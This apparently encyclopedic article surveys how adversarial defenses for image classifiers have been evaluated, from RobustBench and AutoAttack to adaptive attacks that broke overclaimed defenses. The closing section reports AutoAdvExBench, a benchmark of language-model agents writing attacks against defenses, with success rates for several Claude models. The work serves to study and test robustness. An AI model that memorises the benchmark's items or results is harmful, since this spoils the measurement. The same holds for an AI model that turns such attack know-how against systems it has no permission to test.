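Each row of RobustBench's main table gives a model's rank, paper title, clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack, and "best known" robust accuracy. The next columns flag networks on which AutoAttack may be unreliable, show whether extra data was used, and list the architecture and place of publication. Notes under the title record anything unusual, such as generated training images or an ensemble of several networks.

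The best known accuracy is the lowest that any accepted evaluation has found, and it determines the rank. In 82 of the 98 rows it equals the AutoAttack figure, and in 11 more it is lower by at most 0.13 points. Only five networks lose more than that, but three of them would otherwise stand among the top five:

| Network | AutoAttack | Best known | Rank by AutoAttack | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
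| MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 1 | 2 |
| MeanSparse RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 3 | 7 |
| WideResNet-70-16 with neural ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% | 5 | 16 |

MeanSparse is a 2024 method that adds an operation to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. The best known figures for both MeanSparse networks come from attacks that approximate this operation when computing gradients. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used the AutoAttack column and so named the first of them the most robust CIFAR-10 network. RobustBench ranks networks by best known accuracy and puts it second, behind the network by Bartoldson and colleagues on which it is based. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, a MeanSparse network also has the highest AutoAttack accuracy, 44.78%, but ranks second with a best known accuracy of 42.25%.

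Croce and colleagues introduced the extra-data mark because additional training images give a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy, but it mainly identifies networks trained on additional collected images. Of the 98 CIFAR-10 entries, 26 have the mark. Another 22 are marked as using no extra data, although their notes disclose that they used images from a generative model. The first-ranked network is one of these 22 and used 300 million generated images, 6,000 times as many as the CIFAR-10 training set contains. The MeanSparse network made from it does have the mark, possibly because submitters fill in that field themselves.

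To compare training methods that use only the benchmark's own images, a reader therefore has to check both the mark and the notes. The highest entry with neither the mark nor a note about generated images ranks 38th, at 58.09%. All 37 networks above it used additional images.

### Entries and current leaders

In July 2026, Bunzel counted 186 entries in the four tables of defenses against adversarial examples. The table below combines Bunzel's counts with the 2021 figures from Croce and colleagues and the leading networks that RobustBench lists. In a WideResNet's name, the first number is its depth in layers and the second is how many times wider it is than the basic design. Swin-L is a large transformer for images.

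| Dataset and budget | Entries, 2021 | Entries, July 2026 | Leading network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 63 | 98 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 18 | 20 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 14 | 38 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 6 | 30 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

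The ImageNet count is probably one too high, because Bunzel's mean clean accuracy of 73.12% matches the networks in the RobustBench documentation only if the undefended ResNet-50 at the bottom of the list is included. Without it, there are 29 defenses. Croce and colleagues also set an l2 budget for CIFAR-100, but there is no table for it.

The network by Bartoldson and colleagues leads on CIFAR-10 under the l-infinity norm. Both WideResNet-70-16 networks come from the 2023 paper *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, and the Swin-L comes from a method called MIMIR. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network had 45.8% robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD in the original paper and now ranks 79th with 44.04%. Four published defenses at the bottom of the same table have less than 2% robust accuracy, and one of these has 0.00%, the same as an undefended network.

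The best published result may be missing from RobustBench. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) reported beating the previous l-infinity record on ImageNet by 11.4 points under AutoAttack, which would put the new record at about 71%. The network was trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion images. It does not appear in RobustBench's ImageNet table, where the top entry has 59.68%. The tables depend on people to submit networks and volunteers to process them, and both submissions and processing seem to have slowed down. The main CIFAR-10 table has no entry from after 2024. As of August 2025, the RobustBench code had last changed on March 31 of that year, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source software.

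### Corruptions without an attacker

RobustBench also ranks networks on common corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog. The test applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to every test image, and the score is the average accuracy over all 75 combinations. The tables call this score robust accuracy too, but it is not comparable to the adversarial score, which comes from searching for the worst change to each image. The corruption tables have no columns for AutoAttack, best known accuracy or unreliable evaluations.

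The RobustBench corruption table for CIFAR-10 lists 22 networks, with two tied for first place at 92.78%. An undefended network scores 73.46% on this table and 0% under AutoAttack. The best network trained for the usual l-infinity budget ranks 18th, at 82.82%. So adversarial training helps on average, but it can lower accuracy on particular corruptions. In a demonstration on 1,000 images with the heaviest fog, Croce and colleagues measured 74.4% for the undefended network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones.

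Small details of the procedure can change the ranking here too. In May 2022 the maintainers removed an unnecessary resizing step from the ImageNet corruption test, and the top two networks swapped places. They also added a second set of ImageNet corruptions that accounts for a scene's three-dimensional layout, so that fog, for instance, can thicken with distance, but the ranking still uses the original set.

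### The Model Zoo

Many of the listed networks can be downloaded from a collection called the Model Zoo, and a couple of lines of code load any of them by name. Before it existed, a researcher who wanted to test a new attack on ten defenses had to find ten sets of weights and get ten different programs running, which often prepared the images in slightly different ways. Croce and colleagues hoped that, with the Model Zoo, people would stop testing attacks on the same two familiar networks. In 2021 the collection took up about 24 gigabytes, and the storage plan cost two dollars a month.

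The Model Zoo contains 75 of the 98 defenses in the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 table. Some authors did not want their networks included, and the maintainers have not added others. The missing 23 include the 14 lowest-ranked defenses, so anyone who uses the collection to study how defenses have fared will see only robust accuracies of 41.44% or higher.

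## Overclaimed defenses before and after a common test

Researchers can measure how far a paper overclaimed by testing the same network again with a stronger attack:

$$\text{overclaim}=\text{reported robust accuracy}-\text{re-tested robust accuracy}$$

A 2019 paper reported 68.7% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network trained by a method called adversarial interpolation. AutoAttack later reduced the network's accuracy to 36.45%. On the full test set, about 3,200 images that had seemed robust therefore had adversarial examples within the perturbation budget. Because 36.45% is an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy, the overclaim may be larger.

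Overclaiming in this sense is not fraud, because the researchers usually reported what their own attacks had found, and others could often reproduce the result with the same attack. Overclaiming also differs from a defense failing outside its threat model. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defense claimed to withstand changes with an l2 norm of up to 1.5. Fooling it with changes bounded in the l-infinity norm reveals something useful about the defense but does not disprove the claim.

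Overclaims are harder to distinguish from honest bounds that a better attack later lowers slightly. Croce and Hein list the reported robust accuracy of the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 network as 47.04%, and they measured 44.04% with AutoAttack. Small reductions like this are normal. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* describes a later automatic attack that produced lower robust accuracy than existing methods on all of the nearly 50 defended networks tested. If any reduction counted as an overclaim, almost every defense would be overclaimed. There is no natural cutoff, but Croce and Hein counted reductions of more than 10 points separately, and that threshold works well enough here.

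### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues re-tested every defense accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They attacked each of the nine within its own stated threat model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

| Defense | Dataset | Accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy after re-testing |
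|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which moves an image toward more typical ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

Thermometer encoding shows how a defense's robust accuracy can be overestimated. The original paper tested the defense with an attack designed for the encoded inputs, which consist only of zeros and ones, and reported 80% accuracy. Athalye's group ran the same attack and also got 80%. They then kept the real encoding for computing the network's answers but replaced its abrupt steps with smooth ramps for computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 30%, which was lower than adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The original paper had also reported that adversarial examples transferred from another network lowered accuracy to 67%. A white-box attacker can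 use transferred examples too, so the robust accuracy could not have been 80%.

"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" tested its resizing defense by attacking a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible. Athalye's group averaged the gradient over randomly drawn patterns, which reduced the defense's accuracy to zero.

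Both defenses without obfuscated gradients were forms of adversarial training, and the re-tests did not contradict their claims. Nine papers is a small sample, but Athalye's group had not chosen them because they looked weak. One of the seven others was a method for detecting adversarial examples, whose developers said they had not intended it as a defense. Even without it, most of the eligible defenses at that conference had failed.

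### Guidelines and better-tested defenses

Carlini and colleagues published guidelines in February 2019 to prevent such mistakes. They advised authors to state a precise threat model, finish designing the defense, and then try as hard as they could to break it. Running existing attacks at their default settings was not enough, because those attacks were designed against earlier defenses. Authors were supposed to ask why an attack might fail on their own defense and change the attack accordingly.

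In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020. They then re-tested thirteen defenses from three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and circumvented all of them.

The failure of all thirteen defenses can't be used to estimate how often defenses failed in general, because Tramèr and his co-authors chose defenses that illustrated different ideas and left out any they expected to fail in the same way as one already chosen. But they chose the thirteen before attacking them and reported every result. At least five of the thirteen papers appeared in 2020, after the guidelines had been available for some time.

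One of the thirteen was k-winners-take-all. The paper introducing it reported 50.0% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Its gradient attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps, and its black-box test used transfer attacks rather than querying the network directly. The network's output jumps abruptly, so the gradient at a single point was almost useless. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

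Another of the thirteen defenses was a detector that added noise to an image and rejected the image if the network's class scores changed in a suspicious way. The original paper reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Ordinary PGD makes the network unusually confident in the wrong answer, which the detector could detect. Tramèr's group instead adjusted each image until its scores resembled those of a normal image from another class. After they also made those scores stable under noise, the attack fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught none of the altered images.

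Tramèr's group used well-known techniques, and its attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. The defenders had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Tramèr's group contacted the teams behind all thirteen papers. One team did not respond to the first message, and the others agreed that the attacks worked. Every team had also published its code or provided it on request. This makes poor testing a much better explanation for the overclaimed results than deliberate misreporting.

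### More than fifty networks under one attack

In March 2020, a month after the paper by Tramèr's group, Croce and Hein published the first version of AutoAttack along with a much larger re-test, covering more than 50 networks from 35 recent conference papers. They used the original networks where they could and otherwise retrained them with the authors' code. Some authors did not reply or could not supply a network or code, so the sample was not random.

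Of the 49 networks that did not use randomness, 48 had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than their original papers reported. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 of them and by more than 30 points for 8. A version of AutoAttack adapted to randomness also lowered all nine reported figures for randomized defenses, seven of them by more than 10 points.

The following three CIFAR-10 networks show how different the outcomes could be. The middle column gives accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, the kind of loss most authors had used.

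| Training method | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local linearization | 52.81% | 55.70% | 52.84% |
| Adversarial training with unlabeled images | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.53% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 36.45% |

The network trained with local linearization was the only one of the 49 for which the attack in its original paper had done slightly better than AutoAttack. That attack ran PGD for 200 iterations from each of 180 starting points, which took far more computation than AutoAttack. The second network lost about three points, as many others did.

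For adversarial interpolation, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy found fewer adversarial examples than the original evaluation had. A careful researcher could have run that attack for a long time and still believed the reported accuracy of 68.7%. With the targeted DLR loss, Auto-PGD lowered accuracy to 37.54%, nearly as far as the full AutoAttack did. Across all 49 networks, Auto-PGD lowered accuracy below the reported figure for 21 with cross-entropy and 45 with the targeted loss. Changing the loss could therefore have prevented much of the overclaiming in this sample.

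Most gaps were modest, with a median reduction of 3.92 points across the 46 networks in Croce and Hein's main table. A uniform overclaim of that size would have left the ranking unchanged, but the large errors were concentrated in a few papers that reported some of the best results. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at exactly 8/255, four of the five with the highest reported accuracies had less than 37% under AutoAttack, well below the Mądry group's network from 2017. Adversarial interpolation had the highest published accuracy, but adversarial training with unlabeled images had the highest under AutoAttack.

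### Did overclaiming end?

For a time, Croce and Hein continued to list the robust accuracy each paper reported beside the AutoAttack result. Their list for CIFAR-10 under the l-infinity norm has both figures for 42 networks, some of which were also in the original study.

| Papers that appeared | Networks | Median gap | Largest gap | Gaps above 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to March 2020 | 31 | 3.92 points | 69.87 points | 9 |
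| April to November 2020 | 11 | 0.00 points | 0.01 points | 0 |

The gap of 69.87 points belongs to manifold regularization. The paper on that method reported 71.22% robust accuracy in March 2020, and AutoAttack reduced it to 1.35%. For papers from April 2020 on, the reported and re-tested CIFAR-10 figures agree almost perfectly. The six CIFAR-100 networks from those papers have gaps of 0 to 0.82 points.

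However, agreement this close almost certainly means that many authors had started running AutoAttack themselves. When Croce and Hein rerun it on the same network, they get the same answer, whether or not a better attack exists. The gap between reported accuracy and AutoAttack's result was a good measure of overclaiming while authors chose their own attacks. Once authors report AutoAttack's result, the gap will be near zero even if AutoAttack overestimates the network's robustness.

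For papers from 2021 or later, the main CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench shows the robust accuracy a paper originally reported only if it is lower than AutoAttack's result. It does this for only eight networks, from three papers. Their reported figures are 0.01 to 0.37 percentage points lower than AutoAttack's because the papers used additional or stronger attacks. The table would omit an overclaimed figure, so these eight networks cannot show how common overclaiming has been since 2020.

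The best known accuracies are a better test because some come from outside AutoAttack. Of the 98 defenses in the table, 54 were published in 2021 or later. For 50 of these, the best known figure is within 0.13 points of AutoAttack's. One of the other four is MixedNUTS, which combines two networks, and its own authors supplied the lower figure. For the remaining three, and a similar network in the CIFAR-100 table, researchers added a component to a network that was already robust.

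| Network with added component | Original network, AutoAttack | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

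In AutoAttack tests, each of the four additions appeared to improve robust accuracy by between 1 and almost 5 points. Adapting the attack, or transferring adversarial examples from the original network, lowered all four scores below the original network's AutoAttack score. These results remove the evidence that the additions helped, but they don't prove that the additions made the networks weaker, because the original networks may not have faced equally strong attacks.

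These errors are much smaller than the 30 points or more that Croce and Hein found in 2020, but they still matter on a leaderboard where neighboring entries often differ by a quarter of a point. For most of the other 50 networks, the table lists no independent attack that did better than AutoAttack. That could mean AutoAttack's estimates are accurate, or that nobody has tried very hard to improve on them.

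The listed networks also don't represent all defenses. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports more than eight thousand papers on adversarial machine learning from 2018 to 2023. Only some of these propose defenses, but 98 entries are still a small selection. In 2020, Croce and Hein asked authors for their networks, including some whose claims then failed. But RobustBench mostly depends on submissions, and authors who discover that AutoAttack breaks their defense have little reason to submit it. This alone could shrink the gap among listed networks.

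Testing outside the leaderboards also remained uneven. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) criticized researchers for comparing attacks that had been tested on different models, with unverified code and unequal amounts of computation. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defenses and others break them. But the large re-tests it cites were all published by 2020, so they provide little evidence of whether the cycle has slowed since.

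### Which change made the difference

Several things changed at about the same time, and the dates help to separate some of them.

The guidelines came before AutoAttack but did not end overclaiming on their own. Papers published a year after the guidelines still overclaimed, some of them enormously. But the guidelines may have made researchers more willing to adopt AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack's popularity as a response to them. If so, the guidelines deserve part of the credit for AutoAttack's effect, though we can't tell how much from the dates.

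RobustBench opened in October 2020, too late to explain the first matching results. Of the 11 networks in the later group, two come from a paper that appeared in April and seven from papers that appeared in October, whose experiments were probably mostly done before then. These dates are imperfect evidence, because authors may have revised their figures after first posting a paper. Croce and Hein also had their own public table by August at the latest, so a ranking could have had an influence before RobustBench. However, robust-ml.org, a public list without a standard attack, had much less effect.

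The move toward adversarial training could explain why the largest gaps disappeared, but not why the smaller ones did. In Croce and Hein's 2020 study, networks trained by fairly standard forms of the method typically lost between 2.5 and 5 points. Removing the nine largest overclaims from the 31 earlier networks in the table by date leaves a median gap of about 3 points. If researchers had only stopped proposing defenses that failed badly, the median should have stayed near 3. It fell to zero, most plausibly because researchers began testing their own defenses with the same attack that others used to check them.

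Feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and bilateral adversarial training were all called adversarial training, but their reported accuracies were between 24 and 40 points too high. The method that had repeatedly held up was training on strong, multi-step attacks, as Mądry's group had done. Croce and colleagues noted in 2021 that the best entries were still variants of this method, improved with extra data and other additions.

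The effect of independent re-testing is harder to isolate. It directly corrected the neural ODE and MeanSparse scores, where AutoAttack had overestimated robustness and additional attacks exposed the error. It may also have discouraged authors from making claims that others could easily disprove. But AutoAttack made checking easy for authors and outsiders at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the listed figures whether authors wanted accurate results or feared embarrassment.

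Defenses outside RobustBench's rules offer a rough comparison. Their authors had the same guidelines but no equally reliable standard attack, and some of these defenses still failed after 2020 (see the next section). This fits the view that a free, automatic attack was the most important change for the defenses it could handle. The reason the very large gaps disappeared is less clear, because better testing, safer choices of method, the entry rules and authors' decisions not to submit would all have had the same effect. Separating these causes would require re-testing a random sample of later papers, including those with no network submitted to a leaderboard.

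## A fixed attack compared with an attack built for the defense

Authors who report AutoAttack's result are responsible for any errors in it. Arguably, AutoAttack will miss more adversarial examples the longer researchers rely on it.

### Why passing a known test could come to mean less

The argument has four steps:

1. AutoAttack is public and fixed, so researchers can run it on a defense as often as they like before publishing.
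2. They try many designs and publish the ones that score well.
3. A design can score well because it is robust or because the four attacks miss its adversarial examples.
4. Choosing designs by their score favors both kinds, so misses are more common among published defenses than among all the designs that researchers tried.

Suppose researchers honestly try 100 changes to a network, without looking for weaknesses in the test. Five changes raise its robust accuracy by a point and the other 95 do nothing, but for ten of those 95, AutoAttack happens to miss enough adversarial examples that measured accuracy also rises by a point. If the researchers publish every change that appears to gain a point, they publish 15, ten of which do nothing. AutoAttack overstated the robustness of only ten of the 100 designs, but those ten make up two thirds of the published ones.

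Croce and colleagues saw this risk from the start and called it overadaptation. The first step of the argument is plainly true. The second is hard to check, because authors rarely publish the designs they discarded. The argument depends mostly on the third step, which is more plausible for some types of defense than others. When Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected defenses to attack for *AutoAdvExBench*, they kept only one or a few of the dozens of variants of adversarial training, because the variants differ in ways that matter for training but not for an attacker. If AutoAttack misses about the same number of images on each variant, picking the one with the best score does little harm. The argument is much stronger for defenses that add a new component to the network. It predicts errors like the neural ODE and MeanSparse entries, whose apparent gains vanished under other attacks.

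### RobustBench's replies

RobustBench has three safeguards against overadaptation. The first is to restrict entries, but some networks with masked gradients still meet the restrictions. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* describes strong gradient masking in networks that are fully differentiable and have no components, such as JPEG compression, that destroy gradients outright.

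The second safeguard, an automatic warning or flag, goes back to the k-winners-take-all network of Xiao and colleagues. The original paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues noticed that the Square Attack had lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient-based attacks finished, a known sign of masked gradients. They therefore ran the Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%.

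Of 10,000 test images, 5,240 seemed robust at first, 1,850 after AutoAttack and 740 after the restarts. AutoAttack exposed three quarters of the overclaim found by the two tests, but its score was still more than twice the lowest known figure, 7.40%. Even that figure may be too high, because Tramèr's group had already brought a similar network's accuracy close to zero.

AutoAttack now prints a warning when the Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient-based attacks achieved, and RobustBench marks the entry. A difference of 21 images in 10,000 is enough to trigger the warning. But if a defense defeats all four attacks, there is no such difference, so the network gets a high score without a warning.

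The last safeguard is the column for the best known robust accuracy, where anyone's adaptive attack can count. This is the most direct answer to overadaptation, since an author cannot prepare for an attack that somebody will invent later. But it relies on people attacking the listed defenses. Carlini and colleagues observe that academics don't usually consider breaking a single defense a research contribution, and that published attack papers tend to break eight or more at once. A researcher therefore has little to gain from spending a week attacking the defense ranked 30th.

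### Defenses that optimize at test time

Defenses outside the rules give some idea of what happens without a reliable standard attack. Some of these run an optimization on every image they classify, either to clean up the image or to adjust the network. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal et al., 2022) re-tested nine of them. The table shows the eight tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The fourth column gives the robust accuracy of the underlying network without the defense, and the last shows how many times longer it takes to classify an image with the defense.

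| Defense | Reported | Re-tested | Without the defense | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE layer | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Raising the loss for all classes at once | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Contrastive purification | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Purification with a learned detector | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Purification with a score-based model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
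| One-step purification | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Purification by label consistency | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |

The first four defenses made an already robust network slightly worse. The ninth, tested at a budget of only 2/255, fell from 34.5% to 5.6%. These papers date from about 2020 to 2022, when authors whose defenses met RobustBench's rules were already reporting figures that AutoAttack reproduced almost exactly. The nine defenses are not a random sample, but the contrast is large.

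The anti-adversary defense scored high without making the network more robust. It takes the network's first answer and changes the image to make the network more confident in that answer. The answer stays the same, apart from rare rounding effects, so any image that fools the original network also fools the defended one. But the network becomes very confident almost everywhere and the loss becomes flat, which leaves no useful gradient for PGD and no useful change in scores for the Square Attack. In the re-test, robust accuracy under RayS, an attack that needs only the label, was 66.6% both with and without the defense. Transferring adversarial examples from the undefended network lowered the defended network's accuracy to 63.7%. A comparison between the Square Attack and gradient-based attacks, as in RobustBench's flag, could easily miss this kind of failure.

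The neural ODE result came from a detail in AutoAttack, which returns an image unaltered when it finds no adversarial example for it. The defense's developers had sensibly tested the defended network on images that AutoAttack produced against the original network. Because the original network was fairly robust, most of those images were unaltered, and the defended network got 60.9% right. Croce and colleagues repeated the test with Auto-PGD and kept the altered images even when they had failed to fool the original network, and accuracy fell to 52.2%. RobustBench's rule against optimization loops had not excluded this design, and the neural ODE network in its main table uses the same kind of layer.

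No single attack was best against all nine defenses. For the label-consistency defense, the evaluators had to average gradients over the intermediate images that the purification produced. For the score-based defense, the original evaluation had approximated a gradient that could have been computed exactly. The evaluators took every technique from earlier papers, but they had to work out which ones to combine. This supports RobustBench's decision to exclude such defenses until a standard test exists, though the exclusion also means that the leaderboard doesn't help researchers working on them.

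### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. DiffPure, a defense from 2022, uses a diffusion model to clean images before an ordinary classifier labels them. It adds enough noise to mask an attacker's changes, then uses the model to remove the noise. RobustBench excludes DiffPure because this process is random.

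Under AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses, DiffPure kept 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the best adversarially trained networks. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) examined how researchers had been testing defenses like DiffPure and proposed a more reliable procedure. *DiffAttack* (2023) added a loss on the partly cleaned images and beat earlier adaptive attacks by a large margin. *ADBM* (2024) computed the exact gradient through all the denoising steps, averaged it over many random runs and gave PGD more iterations. This attack lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy to 45.83%.

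Averaging over random runs can go wrong. Suppose that half of the runs would misclassify an image if a certain red value went up, and the other half if it went down. The two gradients cancel, and the attack stands still although either direction would have fooled half the runs. In 2024 Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *DiffHammer*, proposed an attack that avoids this. It repeats two steps:

1. Estimate which of the sampled runs a single change could fool together.
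2. Average the gradients with most of the weight on those runs, and update the image.

Wang and colleagues also questioned the practice of testing each altered image once. Someone trying to get past a login check can submit the same image again and needs only one success. If an altered image fools a randomized classifier with probability p on each try, it succeeds at least once in ten tries with probability

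$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

For p = 0.2 this is 89%. At a budget of 4/255, half the usual size, DiffPure classified 66.62% of the attacked images correctly on average, but only 35.16% correctly every time. Part of that gap comes from the defense's own inconsistency, since accuracy on unaltered images also falls from 90.98% on average to 76.56% every time. Whether images should have to be classified correctly every time depends on whether the threat model lets an attacker resubmit them. The average doesn't depend on this, and it was about three points higher, at 69.80%, under the averaged PGD attack. *DiffBreak*, a later study, likewise attributes the apparent strength of diffusion-based purification to inaccurate gradients and single-try testing, and concludes that the defense collapses once both are corrected.

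In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* still used DiffPure's old figure, 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under randomized AutoAttack, as a comparison for its own result of 76.63% under the same attack. Its defense is a network of coupled oscillators with random starting states. If the new figure held, it would exceed the top entry in RobustBench's main table without adversarial training. The paper also tests the network with PGD, the Square Attack and transferred examples, which is more than many earlier papers did. But these are all general-purpose tests, and DiffPure's robust accuracy fell about 25 points when researchers switched from such a test to an attack built for it.

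*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* takes the problem more seriously. It proposes a classifier whose internal state can change abruptly, and warns that running AutoAttack on it directly would give a false sense of security. Its author therefore runs AutoAttack on several smoother stand-ins for the network and tests the resulting adversarial examples on the real one. This is much better, though the same person designed both the defense and the test.

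### Ensemble everything everywhere

In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan published a defense called "Ensemble everything everywhere" and claimed a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, again without adversarial training. The defense makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds noise to each and feeds them all into one network. Classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each score the possible classes. CrossMax then rescales these scores and takes the third-highest score for each class across the layers, so that one or two fooled layers cannot determine the answer.

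There were good reasons to take the defense seriously. It did well under AutoAttack. Also, when someone started from a blank image and changed it without limit so that the network would classify it as a cat, cat-like features appeared. Robust networks often have this property, and it suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with its authors' code and built up an attack in stages. Each row below the AutoAttack result adds to the attack in the row above it.

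| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More runs and steps, and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Ordinary PGD with many steps did better than AutoAttack, probably because the extra steps helped against the noise. The largest single improvement on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with an average while building the attack, which shows that CrossMax had been masking the gradients. The figures come from only 100 test images, but sampling error cannot explain a 50-point drop on CIFAR-10.

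An existing check would have shown that the attack in the original evaluation was too weak. The evaluator retrains the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the same attack. A strong enough attack would find one every time, but this one succeeded only 60% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that breaking a defense no longer takes new ideas, only thorough use of known ones, and that running AutoAttack is not sufficient. But in the first version of their paper, their own custom attack had a bug that let the changes grow to ten times the allowed size, because each stage measured them from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. Fort found the error. The defense still failed after the bug was fixed, but for a while the published evidence against it was wrong. A custom attack may have only its author to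 find such mistakes, while AutoAttack's code has had thousands of users. Zhang's group now recommends saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program, which would have caught this bug.

### Better fixed tests

If custom attacks take skill and can contain bugs, a stronger standard attack might be a good compromise. AttackBench, a project by Cinà and colleagues, compares attacks in the way that RobustBench compares defenses. It ran 102 attacks on nine networks, with the same limit on the number of passes through the network for each. The score, called optimality, uses the curve of a network's accuracy against the size of the budget. A strong attack pulls this curve down quickly and leaves little area under it:

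$$\text{optimality}=\frac{A_0-A_{\text{attack}}}{A_0-A_{\text{best}}}$$

A₀ is the area under the accuracy curve if accuracy stayed at its clean value up to the budget at which the best attacks bring it to zero. A_best is the area left when the most successful attack is used on each image. If A₀ is 18, A_best is 8 and one attack leaves 9, that attack removes 9 of the 10 units that the best attacks remove, so its optimality is 90%.

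Auto-PGD, the core of AutoAttack, was among the four methods that consistently did best, but its results depended heavily on the implementation. On CIFAR-10, one software library's version scored 90.9% and another's scored 26%. In the example above, a score of 26% would mean an area of 15.4, close to the result with no attack. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Describing an attack only as "Auto-PGD" therefore leaves out important information, and RobustBench's practice of running one agreed program has an easily overlooked benefit.

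In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) also assembled new ensembles from minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the network, so one run gives the accuracy at every perturbation budget. Their procedure starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack, or the longer run of an attack, that raises optimality most per additional pass. They tested the resulting ensembles on 13 defenses not used in the selection. Under the l2 norm, an ensemble with 4,000 passes per image matched or beat AutoAttack, which used up to 7,566, on 12 of the 13. Under the l-infinity norm, the ensembles did so on 10 of the 13.

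These comparisons cover whole curves, so they don't translate directly into lower scores at 8/255. The evidence on listed scores suggests small corrections for ordinary networks. In 2021, for instance, an additional attack lowered the scores of RobustBench's three leading CIFAR-10 entries by 0.01 to 0.06 points. Better attack ensembles make testing somewhat more accurate and require less computation, but once published they are fixed attacks too, and researchers can select designs that score well against them in the same way.

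### Can AI agents build the attack?

If breaking a defense mostly means applying known techniques carefully, a program might be able to do it. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to test whether language models can. They started with 612,495 papers and narrowed them to 211 varied defenses with public code. They could not get most of that code to run within a few hours, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defenses from a self-study course, which use the same ideas in short, clear code.

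An agent receives the code of a defense, 1,000 images and a budget, and must return altered versions of the images, using any method. The attack succeeds if it cuts the defense's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unaltered images. The agent in the first study worked through four stages: running the defense, making it differentiable, trying a one-step attack and extending that attack to many steps.

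| Agent's model or models | Course exercises | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
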